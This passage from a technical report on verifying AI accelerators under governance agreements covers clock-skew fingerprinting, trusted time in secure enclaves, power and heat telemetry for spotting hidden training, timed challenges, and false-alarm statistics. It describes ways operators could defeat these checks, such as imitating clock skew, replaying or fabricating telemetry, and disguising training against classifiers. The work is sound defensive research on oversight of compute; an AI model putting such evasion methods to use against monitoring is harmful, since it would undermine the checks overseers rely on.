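Clock skew estimates changed little with the location of the device or of the machine measuring it. Kohno and colleagues measured one laptop over home, campus and library connections on both coasts of the United States, and the estimates stayed within 0.67 ppm of each other. When machines in North America, Europe and Asia measured the same device at the same time, their estimates agreed to within 0.56 ppm, except for those from one machine in India with a round trip of more than 300 milliseconds.

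From a separate recording of internet traffic, Kohno and colleagues estimated that clock skew provides about six bits of information, enough to sort devices into roughly 64 equally likely groups. They therefore expected the method to be most useful for showing that a given device was not the one involved. In a data center with 10,000 accelerators, each group would contain more than 150 on average.

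Polčák and Franková found more overlap on a real network. Of the 646 machines active one afternoon, as many as 223 had a clock skew within 1 ppm of zero, probably because software kept correcting their clocks against a time server. Data centers normally synchronize their servers too, so a verifier needs readings from the uncorrected oscillator to fingerprint a machine.

### Imitation and temperature

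An attacker can also copy a clock's skew. Arackaparambil, Bratus and colleagues (2010), in *On the Reliability of Wireless Fingerprinting using Clock Skews*, built a fake Wi-Fi access point that continually took its time from the real one. In one measurement, the real skew was 16.79 ppm and the fake was 16.78. But the fake's readings varied more from one to the next than the real ones did, by 82 percent at the usual rate of ten timestamps a second and by 520 percent at forty. A verifier would have little chance to notice this extra variation in an accelerator that reports once a day.

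*Cloaking the Clock* (Sagong, Ying and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar weakness in cars, whose electronic units send messages at regular intervals. Some intrusion detectors estimate a unit's skew from when its messages arrive. An attacker who cannot change a unit's crystal can still time false messages to match its skew. Both detectors tested missed the imitation in every hardware trial, including on a real car. Signed timestamps make this harder, since the attacker can delay a signed reading but cannot alter it.

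Kohno and colleagues did not test the effects of temperature rigorously. In *Hot or Not* (2006), Murdoch used temperature to identify servers hidden behind Tor, a network that conceals where a server is. Requests sent through Tor make the hidden server work harder, which warms it and changes its clock skew. An observer can send these requests while collecting timestamps directly from suspected servers, and look for one whose skew rises and falls with the requests. Murdoch tested this on a private Tor network.

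Clock skew varies little in a room with a steady temperature. One PC in Murdoch's study had a constant skew of 125 ppm, and the part that varied with temperature changed by only about 0.15 ppm while the temperature changed by less than a degree. A GPU that starts a large training run may warm its board by much more, so an overseer should expect some change in skew when the workload or the cooling changes.

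### Would skew reveal a swapped board?

Suppose someone replaces the oscillator that drives an accelerator's signed clock, and the new oscillator's skew is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 55 ppm range found in Kohno and colleagues' laboratory. If the verifier can measure skew to within 1 ppm, the chance that the new oscillator matches the old one is 2 in 55, or about 4 percent, so the verifier would probably detect the change. Real skews cluster together, so the true chance of a match is likely to be higher.

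Swapping the whole accelerator would normally change its attestation key, and a changed key is much better evidence than clock skew. Skew is more useful when the key appears to be the same, for instance because someone has copied it to another device or replaced only the oscillator. A legitimate move to another server could change the skew if the server supplies the clock signal, but should not if the oscillator is on the accelerator's own board.

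Ageing is unlikely to explain a sudden change, because 5 ppm a year is only about 0.1 ppm a week. A repair, a warmer position in the building or a software update is more plausible. Kohno and colleagues saw the skew of a Windows laptop change when it switched to battery power. They also saw the skews of several laboratory PCs shift slightly one morning, apparently because of something an administrator did. If many accelerators change together, the overseer should first check the cooling, the software and the verifier's own clock. A change in only one accelerator suggests a cause on that board.

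Two verifiers can record different skews for the same chip because their own clocks differ. Arackaparambil and colleagues show that subtracting the skew between the two verifiers' clocks corrects for this almost exactly. One of their laptops measured a skew of 16.77 ppm for an access point and 10.48 ppm for a second laptop. The second laptop should therefore have measured the access point's skew as 6.29 ppm, and it measured 6.38 ppm. Two governments could compare their records of a chip in the same way.

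A careful attacker could install an adjustable oscillator and tune it to match the original's skew. The replacement might still respond differently to heat, so a verifier could compare the skew at different temperatures before and after the suspected change. Nobody appears to have tested this on accelerators, and the operator controls the temperature.

### Trusted time in secure hardware

Even a protected program can receive the wrong time. Anwar and Srivastava list three threats in *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time*: manipulation of the hardware timer, attacks by software such as the operating system, and deliberate network delay.

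An enclave in Intel's SGX has no clock of its own and relies on the processor's time stamp counter, which runs at a fixed rate. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) explain in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* that the first version of SGX had to get the counter's value through the operating system, which could change it. In the second version, an enclave can read the counter directly, but the operating system can interrupt the enclave at any time, and the host can alter the counter before the enclave resumes.

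Intel has deprecated its trusted-time function for SGX and notes that some cloud companies use a remote time source instead. A TPM on the same server is another option, but Bettinger and colleagues point out that an attacker who owns the TPM can set its clock to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow, which is 7.8 hours over a day. A TPM clock that falls an hour behind in a day therefore does not prove that the server was off for an hour, and the verifier should also check the reset count.

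*Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (2019) describes TimeSeal, which improved the resolution of Intel's trusted clock from one second to less than a millisecond. TimeSeal kept the error to milliseconds while the operating system was attacking it, but it depended on the function that Intel later deprecated.

*Triad* (2023) has several machines help one another keep time. Each machine runs an enclave that monitors its own counter. After any interruption, the enclave stops trusting its time and asks the other enclaves for theirs, or a remote time server if none of them answers. To learn how fast its counter runs, the enclave asks the time server to wait for a set period before replying. However, the enclave can't distinguish a delay added by an attacker from a difference in clock speed.

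Bettinger and colleagues built a public version of Triad and found that, even without an attack, most of the clocks were wrong by about 110 ppm, and one by 210 ppm, because Triad measures the counter's speed over only about a second. The standard limit for NTP, the usual protocol for synchronizing computers, is 15 ppm. A host that delayed selected messages could make its own enclave's clock run fast or slow. Triad's enclaves also adopt whichever time is furthest ahead, so a single fast clock could push the clocks on honest machines ahead of the real time.

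*TriHaRd*, a second 2025 paper by Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, proposes a replacement for Triad in which enclaves compare clocks but never copy one another's time. Each enclave measures its counter's speed over a longer period, such as 100 seconds, and has its clock rechecked at least about every 1.5 seconds. It also raises an alarm if the counter jumps by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption. In a test with one of three enclaves under attack, that enclave's clock lost 93 milliseconds every second under Triad, or more than two hours a day. Under TriHaRd, it stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time but was available only 60 percent of the time.

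TriHaRd works only if fewer than half of the hosts are malicious. In a data center, one operator controls all of them, so an overseer would have to place some of the machines elsewhere or check each clock against a time server the overseer runs. TriHaRd also assumes that the attacker wants the time service to keep running, but an operator with something to hide might be willing to let it stop.

Newer processors protect a whole virtual machine's clock. Intel's TDX, the successor to SGX for this purpose, reports an error if the hypervisor tries to shift the counter, and AMD's SecureTSC keeps such changes from affecting a customer's virtual machine. Neither feature provides a clock for the GPU. The designers of an accelerator with a clock that the host could not set would also have to restrict which firmware on the chip could set it. In the RISC-V toolkit described above, any firmware with the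 highest privileges can set the time counter, not just the trusted part.

### Slow clocks and missing minutes

A host-level attacker can change any clock that the host supplies, and can delay reports or cut the chip's power. Changing the cooling or the workload may also alter the skew by a few parts per million. But this attacker cannot add time to a counter that only the root of trust controls. A board-level attacker can replace the oscillator and so choose how fast the counter runs. A root-of-trust attacker or a key holder can report any time, and the key holder can also calculate readings that match the chip's usual skew.

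An attacker can make a clock run slow with one lasting change. If a board-level attacker slows the clock by 50 ppm before the overseer first sees the chip, the error looks like that of an ordinary crystal, but the attacker gains only 4.3 seconds a day. A clock that runs 1 percent slow loses more than 14 minutes a day, which a verifier with its own clock would easily detect.

Hiding an interruption is harder because the missing time appears all at once. After a ten-minute outage, the counter is 600 seconds behind at the next report, whatever its usual skew. An attacker making up the time by running the clock 50 ppm fast would need about 139 days. Making it up within 12 hours would require running the clock about 1.4 percent fast. Two daily reports might then show the right total, because they reveal only the average clock speed between them. A report at an unexpected time between the two would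 expose the error.

A board-level attacker might also keep the counter powered while the rest of the chip is off, so that the counter loses no time. An overseer therefore needs to know which parts of the chip share the clock's power supply. If the whole chip loses power, correcting the clock alone will not hide the outage, because a durable boot count will also have risen.

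## Power, heat and utilization against the declared workload

Counters and clocks can show that a chip was on, but not what it was computing. Power, temperature and utilization are better evidence of the workload, because training a model loads a chip differently from answering users' questions. On today's accelerators, though, these readings reach the verifier only through the host.

### What the readings measure

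Software on the host gets the readings from the driver. On NVIDIA GPUs it uses the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), and the command-line tool nvidia-smi prints the same values. Monitoring programs often read them about once a second.

| Reading | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Watts that the whole board draws | Which part of the board uses them |
| Temperature | Degrees at a sensor on the chip | Whether the load or the cooling changed |
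| Clock speed | Cycles per second | How much work the chip does in each cycle |
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which any program runs on the GPU | How much of the chip that program uses |
| Memory utilization | Share of time in which the chip reads or writes its main memory | How much data it moves |
| Memory used | Megabytes that programs have reserved | Whether they use them |
| Link traffic | Megabytes per second to and from the host or other GPUs | What the data are |
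| Errors | Count of memory and link errors | Whether the cause is age, heat or interference |

Utilization is easier to misread than power or heat. NVIDIA defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period during which at least one program was running on the GPU. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. On the usual server version of the H100, which has 132 main processing units, a program that keeps only one of them busy for the whole period gives a utilization of 100 percent.

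To measure how much arithmetic a chip does, engineers use a different ratio, model FLOPs utilization (MFU). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. MFU is the number of operations per second that the model needs, divided by the chip's rated maximum. If the model needs 400 trillion operations per second and the chip is rated at 1,000 trillion, the MFU is 40 percent. NVML does not report MFU, so the operator has to calculate it from the model's size and speed, which an overseer may not know.

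### How accurate are the power sensors?

Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, ran small test programs on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. They found that the power sensor on the A100 and H100 takes measurements during only 25 percent of the running time. The GPU can draw very different power during the other 75 percent without affecting the reading.

Suppose a GPU draws 700 watts for a quarter of each cycle and 200 watts for the rest, an average of 325 watts. A sensor that measures for only a quarter of each cycle will read 700 watts if that quarter coincides with the busy one, and 200 watts if the two don't overlap. Over a day these errors should largely cancel out, unless the workload stays in step with the sensor. Daily energy is therefore more trustworthy than any single reading.

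The accuracy of built-in power sensors differs between products. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes an external meter for graphics cards and compares it with the built-in readings of two workstation cards. The AMD W7700's readings closely matched the meter, but NVML's readings on an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada did not. For data-center hardware, *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated meter on the power supplies of a server with four H100s, and *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) examined the sensors on and around AMD's MI250X and MI300. The AMD paper still cites the 25 percent finding as a reason why NVIDIA's readings understate energy use. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) checked built-in readings against wall power on two devices,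 then treated them as the true values. An overseer would need to run a similar check on a sample of the actual chips, since a disagreement of a few percent might only reflect the sensor.

### Relations that a true record must satisfy

Someone who invents a power record also has to invent temperatures that fit it. A chip takes time to warm up. In a simple model, its temperature settles at

T = coolant temperature + R × P

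where P is power and R is a constant that depends on the cooling. Suppose the coolant is at 30 °C, R is 0.05 °C per watt, and power jumps from 300 to 700 watts. The chip should warm from 45 to 65 °C, but not at once. If the cooling system has a time constant of 20 seconds, the chip reaches about 58 °C after 20 seconds and 64 °C after a minute. (These values are invented, and each server would need its own.) A record in which temperature jumps in the same second as power, or never moves, is suspicious. A change in fan speed or coolant temperature can also break the pattern, so the verifier needs those readings too.

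Arithmetic also requires energy. Chip power follows roughly

P = αCV²f + P₀

where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each cycle, V is the voltage, f is the clock speed, and P₀ is the power that the chip uses regardless of its work. A chip can waste energy, but it cannot compute without any. A low power reading therefore limits how much hidden computing could have taken place.

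The limit is loose, however, because the energy used per operation varies widely. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and Petrie and Aarne put its maximum heat output at 1,200 watts, or about 0.53 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Operations on shorter numbers use less energy, and fetching data from distant memory uses more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites a range of 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation for an older manufacturing process. The operator chooses the number format and where the data are stored, and a power meter outside the chip does not show either choice.

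In the third relation, the power used by all the chips, the other server parts and the cooling, plus any losses, must equal the reading on the rack's or building's meter. This is the most useful of the three relations if the overseer owns the meter, because the operator then controls only one side of the equation.

### A day of readings that fit training

Suppose an operator has 1,024 B200s and declares that they run a chatbot. According to the declaration, each draws 750 watts during the 12 busiest hours and 450 watts during the other 12. Cooling and other equipment add 250 kilowatts, a figure the overseer measured when the site opened. The overseer's own meter then records the following day:

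| | Expected from the declaration | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Site power by day | 1,018 kW | 1,368 kW |
| Site power by night | 711 kW | 1,368 kW |
| Energy over 24 hours | 20.7 MWh | 32.8 MWh |
| Repeating pattern | None | A dip about once a second |

The recorded day fits training, which doesn't slow down at night when users are asleep. In large training runs, all the chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. If each B200 draws 1,200 watts while computing, spends 70 percent of its time computing, and draws 30 percent less during the exchange, it averages 1,092 watts. The total for 1,024 chips and the other equipment is then 1,368 kilowatts.

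Suppose the host's telemetry matches the declaration, at an average of 600 watts per chip. Then 504 kilowatts are unaccounted for, which is what 420 B200s would draw at full power. Cooling uses more power under a heavier load, but it could hardly explain a gap of that size. Either the reported readings are false or the building contains machines that the operator has not declared.

If the host's telemetry agrees with the meter, nobody has falsified the readings, and the overseer only needs to find out what the chips were doing. An honest operator might have spent the day on batch inference, such as summarizing millions of documents, which can be steady, intensive and periodic. The overseer could ask for the job records and compare them with the traffic to and from the site.

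The power record does not measure how much training the cluster did. At an assumed model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40 percent, the cluster would perform about 8 × 10²² operations a day and would need about 125 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At half that MFU, it would need about 250 days but might draw similar power.

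*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller form of this accounting. Physically secured chips would rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that the operator described them accurately. The overseer would then check that the declared jobs add up to the total estimated from power meters and similar sensors. Baker and colleagues list one necessary step, predicting how much power a given workload should draw on a given cluster, as an open research problem.

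### Telling training from inference

When a model answers a question (inference), it runs only a forward pass, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's weights should change, and an update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training uses about three times as much energy per token (a word or part of a word) as inference. An overseer who doesn't know the number of tokens can't use that ratio directly, but the stages of training also leave patterns over time.

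Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine NVML readings, sampled once a second, from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included ordinary training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and idle GPUs. They then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier. In the last round, the side disguising the training could study the previous classifier's internals.

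An outside sensor can replace the host's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads cover 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The weight update was especially recognizable, as a short, quiet stretch in which the chip mostly waits for its memory. The probe doesn't respond to changes in current slower than 34 cycles a second, so it can be used to identify a pattern but not to measure total energy.

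*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with a single meter for a whole facility, which would take much less equipment than a probe on every GPU. The method divides the power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and finds which frequencies stand out in each. It then searches for the strongest frequency, allowing only slow changes from piece to piece, because the rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down. A simpler test for a fixed frequency missed most runs once the rhythm drifted. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

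| Study | Evidence | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Real readings through the host | 98.2% of all workloads classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Real readings from a probe on one GPU | 97% of all workloads classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated readings from a facility meter | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | 27% of periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

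In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. These studies have since done so and found that disguise is possible but makes training less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The most successful disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations didn't slow the chips, but in a small test it required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

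The tests also favored the overseer in some respects. Before Rahman and Tajdari added disguised examples to the training data, their classifier's detection rate was as low as 0 percent for some disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one GPU with models of up to 21 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility and built the inference side of the simulation themselves. Their method is probably the most relevant to an overseer, because it requires neither the operator's software nor access to individual chips, but it also most needs testing on real hardware.

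Training may leave no pattern at a data center's power meter because batteries or other storage smooth the load. This can be innocent, since power companies dislike loads that rise and fall every second. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

### Why host-reported readings are weak evidence

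A power reading passes from a sensor on the board to the GPU's firmware, then to the driver, a monitoring program and the network. The host controls everything from the driver onward, and the GPU's attestation does not cover the kernel driver.

Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could fabricate readings, or replay those from a permitted workload while running a hidden one. A better classifier would not help, because it would correctly classify the false data. Replayed data would also show the expected relation between power and temperature, because both were measured on a real chip. Only a measurement from outside the record, such as one from the building's meter, could show that the data was false.

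Whether power, heat and utilization readings can be trusted depends on who might be cheating. A cloud company checking whether a customer is secretly training a model controls the host, so it can trust its own readings. If the company is the suspect, Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures apply only if the hardware protects the readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: a path from sensor to monitor that the operator can't alter, a signature with protection against replay, and attestation of the monitoring software itself.

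A signature would stop a host-level attacker from changing a reading, but not from withholding it. A board-level attacker might alter the sensor's circuit so that the chip correctly signs a false value. Someone who controls the root of trust or holds the attestation key could sign any readings. Ansari considers the H100's existing performance counters the weakest basis for monitoring a hostile operator, because their designers intended them for debugging.

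### Timed challenges

In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues proposed four timed calculations, or challenges, that use no sensors. Each loads a different part of the chip, and the answer comes late if other work occupies that part.

In a parallel search puzzle, the GPU must find a number x for which H(salt ‖ x) is below a target, where H is a hash function and the salt is a fresh random value. It can only guess, so thousands of its threads guess at once. Each guess also needs a block of memory, which makes the search inefficient on other kinds of hardware. If the GPU makes R guesses per second and each succeeds with probability p, the average time to a solution is 1/(Rp). Individual times vary widely, so the verifier has to add up many of them. If a free GPU averages one puzzle a second, twenty should take about 20 seconds, and a verifier that accepts a 5 percent rate of false alarms would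 set the limit at 27.9 seconds, plus network delay. A GPU working at two-thirds of that speed would exceed the limit only about 60 percent of the time, so a single round of twenty is weak evidence.

**Sequential delay.** The GPU must square a number T times, keeping only the remainder after division by N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

With g = 2, N = 35 and T = 3, the sequence is 2, 4, 16, 11. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors cannot speed up the computation. In practice, N is the product of two large primes that must stay secret, because anyone who knew them could take a shortcut. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the verifier check the answer without repeating every step. The computation times vary much less than those of the parallel search.

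The GPU multiplies two large matrices, A and B, generated from a random seed. This loads the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. To check the product C without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. A wrong product passes each round with a probability of at most one half, so five rounds reduce the chance to at most about 3 percent. For the matrices in the H100 test, with 32,768 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations and each round of checking takes about 6 billion. Small rounding differences are normal, so the check must allow for them.

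**Memory residency.** The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it sends a nonce and asks for a hash that requires reading that data in random order. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a hidden model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection.

In the tests, a busy GPU answered late. On a T4, an older and smaller data-center GPU, a language model occupying 9 gigabytes delayed the parallel search more than one occupying 2 gigabytes. On an H100, larger models caused longer delays in the matrix test. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of challenge data, response times from the H100's own memory and from the host's differed by more than 350 milliseconds. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out of the GPU and visibly delayed the answer.

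The test takes up 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which an honest customer has paid for. It uses little extra power because it runs only occasionally. The three computing tests need little memory, but they run continuously, draw extra power and slow down legitimate work.

Monfared and colleagues also did not set formal thresholds or measure how often the tests would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest operator. A declared chatbot uses the same circuits as a secret training run, so a late answer shows that the chip was busy but not what it was running. The tests are therefore most informative when the operator has declared the chip idle.

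An undeclared GPU of the same model could also answer in place of the one under test. Tiny rounding differences can reveal the model of the GPU but not the individual chip. An attested report can identify the chip that signed it, but doesn't by itself show that the same chip did the calculation.

### A separate processor that observes the chip

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would give the overseer far more detail. A small, separate computer called the Guarantee Processor would observe the accelerator from inside the same tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have its own keys and clock, so compromising the accelerator's root of trust would not be enough to falsify the Guarantee Processor's records.

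In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through a component called the Interlock, which the Guarantee Processor can read. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each Guarantee Processor creates an encryption key and shares it only with the approved accelerators, so an undeclared chip cannot read the traffic.
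3. During the job, the Guarantee Processor observes the traffic and can take snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times. It stores a hash of each snapshot.
4. Afterward, the operator gives an auditor the snapshots, code and data. The auditor checks that the snapshots match the hashes and that the code leads from one snapshot to the next.

In a more private version, the Guarantee Processor does the checking itself and signs only a statement that the job met the agreed rule. To cheat, an operator would need a false account that fits the network traffic and the memory contents as well as the power readings. For example, chips that exchange weight updates every second would look different from chips that answer users independently.

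The computing an Interlock needs depends on where it is placed. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory, 900 with nearby GPUs and 128 with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic between nearby GPUs would take computing equal to about 3 percent of the H100's capacity, and encrypting all the memory traffic about 11 percent. They favor the network card, which handles less data and which another manufacturer could replace. However, a network card would not have direct access to traffic between GPUs in the same server. It could read the GPU's memory instead, but NVIDIA's current confidential computing mode blocks other companies' devices from doing so.

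Governments that distrust each other would also have to trust the Guarantee Processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and using a microscope to check randomly selected chips against the design. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree.

The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. It must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving an opening for a probe. A box around a whole rack would be easier to design than one around each chip, but technicians would have to open it more often for repairs. Petrie and Aarne think that a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device.

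Nobody has built the complete system, though a prototype uses detailed power measurements. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that a version built into the accelerator would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on it. Adding the parts to existing chips would be faster, but the result would be easier to bypass. Ansari warns that a single processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has established how much the chip would slow down if all the data were checked.

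### Tampering or undeclared work?

In the example of the 1,024 B200s, every chip could be running NVIDIA's original firmware, in which case a search for altered chips would find nothing. Unlike firmware measurements, which are evidence about the chip, telemetry is mainly evidence about workloads.

The evidence points toward tampering when two accounts of the same quantity disagree:

| Finding | What it suggests | Other explanations |
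|---|---|---|
| The outside meter fits training, but the operator declared inference | Undeclared work on chips that may be untouched | Batch inference, or another periodic load |
| Host-reported power is far below the outside meter | Someone altered the host's data | Undeclared machines, or a wrong figure for cooling |
| Power readings that the chip itself signed are far below the outside meter | Someone altered the sensor or the part that signs | A faulty sensor |
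| A supposedly idle chip answers timed challenges late | Undeclared work | Network delay, overheating or a weaker chip |

The second row describes tampering with the host, which needs no access to the chip. Signed readings would make the third row possible, and telemetry would give direct reason to doubt the chip's own reports only in that case.

Much tampering would leave no trace in these readings. Altered firmware might use the same power as the original, and a chip works as before after someone copies its key. A voltage disturbance meant to cause a fault can last far less than a second, so readings taken once a second would probably miss it. Failed attempts to cause a fault this way might appear as repeated drops to idle power when the chip restarts, or as a rise in error counts, although failing memory is a far more common cause of errors.

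## False alarms and how to weigh evidence

A reset, a memory error or a missing report is evidence of tampering only if untampered chips rarely produce it, and in a large fleet they produce all three every day.

### How often untampered chips fail

The best figures come from companies that train large models. One failed GPU can stop a training run on thousands of others, so these companies record every interruption. The rates below are per GPU-year, so at a rate of 0.1, ten GPUs together would have about one event a year.

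Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 0.17 per GPU-year. GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 0.10 per GPU-year. The same paper gives a failure rate of one every 18 minutes for a 100,000-GPU cluster, or about 0.29 per GPU-year. This second figure is higher, perhaps because a larger cluster has more network equipment that can fail.

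Three other studies cover smaller systems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) follows 504 B200s through 55 days of training. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a university supercomputer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year with 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU model from 2017.

| Study | What it counted | Events per GPU-year |
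|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Unexpected interruptions of one training run | 0.17 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions of one training job | 0.10 |
| Lablup | All failure events | 0.22 |
| Lablup | Failures with a GPU error code | 0.13 |
| Cui and colleagues | Memory errors the GPU could not correct | 0.03 (A100), 0.10 (H100) |
| Cui and colleagues | GPUs that the server could no longer reach | 0.009 (A100), 0 (H100) |
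| *DumpsterCluster* | All hardware incidents | 0.45 |
| *DumpsterCluster* | GPUs replaced | 0.008 |

These rates differ mainly because the studies counted different things. The 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified include 48 software bugs, 42 cases of server maintenance and 36 faults in network switches or cables. Replacement is far rarer than interruption. Only eight of the 58 incidents in the V100 cluster required new hardware, and only one of those eight required a new GPU. The zero for H100s is weak evidence that they never lose contact. Delta had only about 240 GPU-years of H100 data, so even if H100s lost contact at the A100's rate, there would be an 11 percent chance of seeing no such event.

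A network failure can also stop a chip's report from arriving. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their rack's switch fail each month, along with 0.051 percent of the switches. A failed switch can block reports from every server that depends on it.

Failure rates for new hardware can change quickly. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the training-failure rate of Meta's AMD MI350X accelerators more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed problems that appeared only at scale. An overseer who took the early rate as normal would later have been too lenient.

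The number of missing reports depends more on availability than on the number of failures. Cui and colleagues found that servers with H100s were available about 99.3 percent of the time. If a verifier sent each of 100,000 such chips one request a day at a random moment, about 700 chips a day would fail to answer because their servers were down. A verifier therefore can't raise an alarm at every missed report, only when a chip has been silent for longer than the agreed limit.

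### One alarm in 400

Suppose 100,000 chips each send one report a day and an untampered chip causes a false alarm once in 10,000 reports. The overseer gets 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If someone has tampered with 10 of the chips and the checks catch 9, then 9 of the year's 3,659 alarms are real, or about one in 400.

The assumed error rate is fairly optimistic. It amounts to 0.037 false alarms per chip-year, well below most of the interruption rates above, so it is achievable only if the verifier can already explain most ordinary failures.

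Repeated alarms from one chip are more informative than a single alarm. If false alarms were independent, only about 65 of the 100,000 chips would have two or more in a year. But real faults cluster, so a chip with five alarms may be defective rather than tampered with. Lablup found that three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job.

### Requiring two signals

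The overseer could investigate only when two different signals appear on the same day. Suppose each signal has the error rate above and catches nine of ten tampered chips. If the signals are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in three years, and both will still flag about eight of ten tampered chips.

This gain shrinks quickly if the signals have common causes:

| Share of the first signal's false alarms that also trigger the second | False double alarms a year | Share of double alarms that are real |
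|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1% | 37 | 18% |
| 50% | 1,825 | 0.4% |

In a data center, one ordinary event often produces several signs at once. A power cut stops the reports, raises the reset count, and leaves the clock behind. A driver update restarts the chip and changes its firmware measurements. A repair can do all of this and may also change the chip's identifier. A gap in the reports, a reset and a slow clock are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence, because one power cut can cause all three.

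An attacker who controls the root of trust can suppress every signal the root reports, so checking two signed signals may catch no more of these attackers than checking one.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if tampered) / P(evidence if not tampered)

Multiplying the odds of tampering before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterward. In the example, 10 of 100,000 chips are tampered with, so the starting odds are about 1 to 10,000. Over a year, a tampered chip has a 90 percent chance of causing an alarm and an untampered one has a 3.6 percent chance. The ratio is 25, so the odds after an alarm are 1 to 400, as before.

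Further evidence can then raise or lower the odds. The percentages in the last two rows are invented:

| Evidence | If tampered | If not tampered | Ratio | Odds afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm during the year | 90% | 3.6% | 25 | 1 to 400 |
| The problem persists after a full power cycle | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| The manufacturer has no record of a repair that the operator cites | 80% | 2% | 40 | 1 to 1 |

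After three pieces of evidence, the chance of tampering is still only about one half. If the manufacturer had confirmed the repair instead, the last ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.98, or about 0.2, and the odds would have fallen to about 1 to 200.

The ratios can be multiplied only if each percentage takes the earlier evidence into account. A failing board might cause alarms and still be failing after a power cycle, so the 5 percent has to be the rate among untampered chips that have already caused an alarm.

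The percentages for untampered chips can come from fleet records, though operators hold most of these. The percentages for tampered chips are much harder to get, because nobody has published data on a population of tampered accelerators. An overseer could pay a team to alter some chips and measure how often the checks detect the changes, but a real attacker might use a different method.

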